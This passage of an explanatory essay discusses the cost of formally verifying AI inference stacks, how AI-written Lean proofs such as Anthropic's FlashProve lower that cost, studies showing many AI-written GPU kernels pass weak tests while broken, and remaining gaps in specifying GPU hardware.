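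A stack with 30,000 lines would take about 69 person-years, or about $21 million at an assumed $300,000 per person-year. A large AI company could afford this once, but every new GPU, model and engine feature would require more proof work. In May 2026, verified code was still expensive enough to be rare in production, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026).

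### What AI-written proofs change

FlashProve suggests that the cost of writing proofs is falling. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic's Claude did most of the work on the code, proofs and papers. The human experts set out six top-level statements, and Claude filled in the steps between them. Lean proofs make up 95.2% of the repository, or nearly 400 MB, and few organisations would have paid people to write that much proof for a prototype.

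Lean checks all those steps so that nobody has to read them, but people still have to read the statements, since a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

The same approach could work for GPU kernels. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) presents a formal description of PTX, built so that language models could write the proofs. A user has to trust that description, the parser, the specification, its preconditions and Lean's proof checker, but not the language model. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) provides 30 Lean specifications for calculations written in PyTorch. That project doesn't try to produce fast kernels, so a developer would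 still have to show that the method works on the heavily tuned kernels that production servers use.

AI-written code makes such proofs more valuable, because ordinary tests miss many of its mistakes. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shrestha (2026) applied stricter checks to 2,638 AI-written kernels that had passed a public system's tests. He found 39.5% clearly broken, including some that gave different results from one run to the next or failed when the input changed shape. A developer who replaced NVIDIA's libraries with AI-written kernels and relied on the usual tests could easily end up with a smaller but less reliable stack.

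The proof checker also becomes part of the TCB, and it can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers dealt with flaws that could have let it accept false proofs. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and a user can run a proof through all of them.

Claude wrote one of the new checkers and proved it consistent, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by an expert. The new checker verified Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds, so repeated checks are quick. Expert supervision takes considerable time, but comparing the effort behind projects like this one directly with seL4's 20 person-years would require a count of the hours spent.

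For an inference stack, the hardest remaining work is probably describing the GPU. A proof about a driver needs an accurate account of what each register and firmware command does, and NVIDIA hasn't published one. An AI agent could infer much of it by observing NVIDIA's driver, but a proof based on a mistaken account could pass and still be worthless.

Maintenance has the same weakness. When a new GPU requires driver changes, agents can rewrite the broken proofs until Lean accepts them. Lean can't check whether the description of the new hardware is right, so people would still have to test it against the GPU or get the details from NVIDIA.
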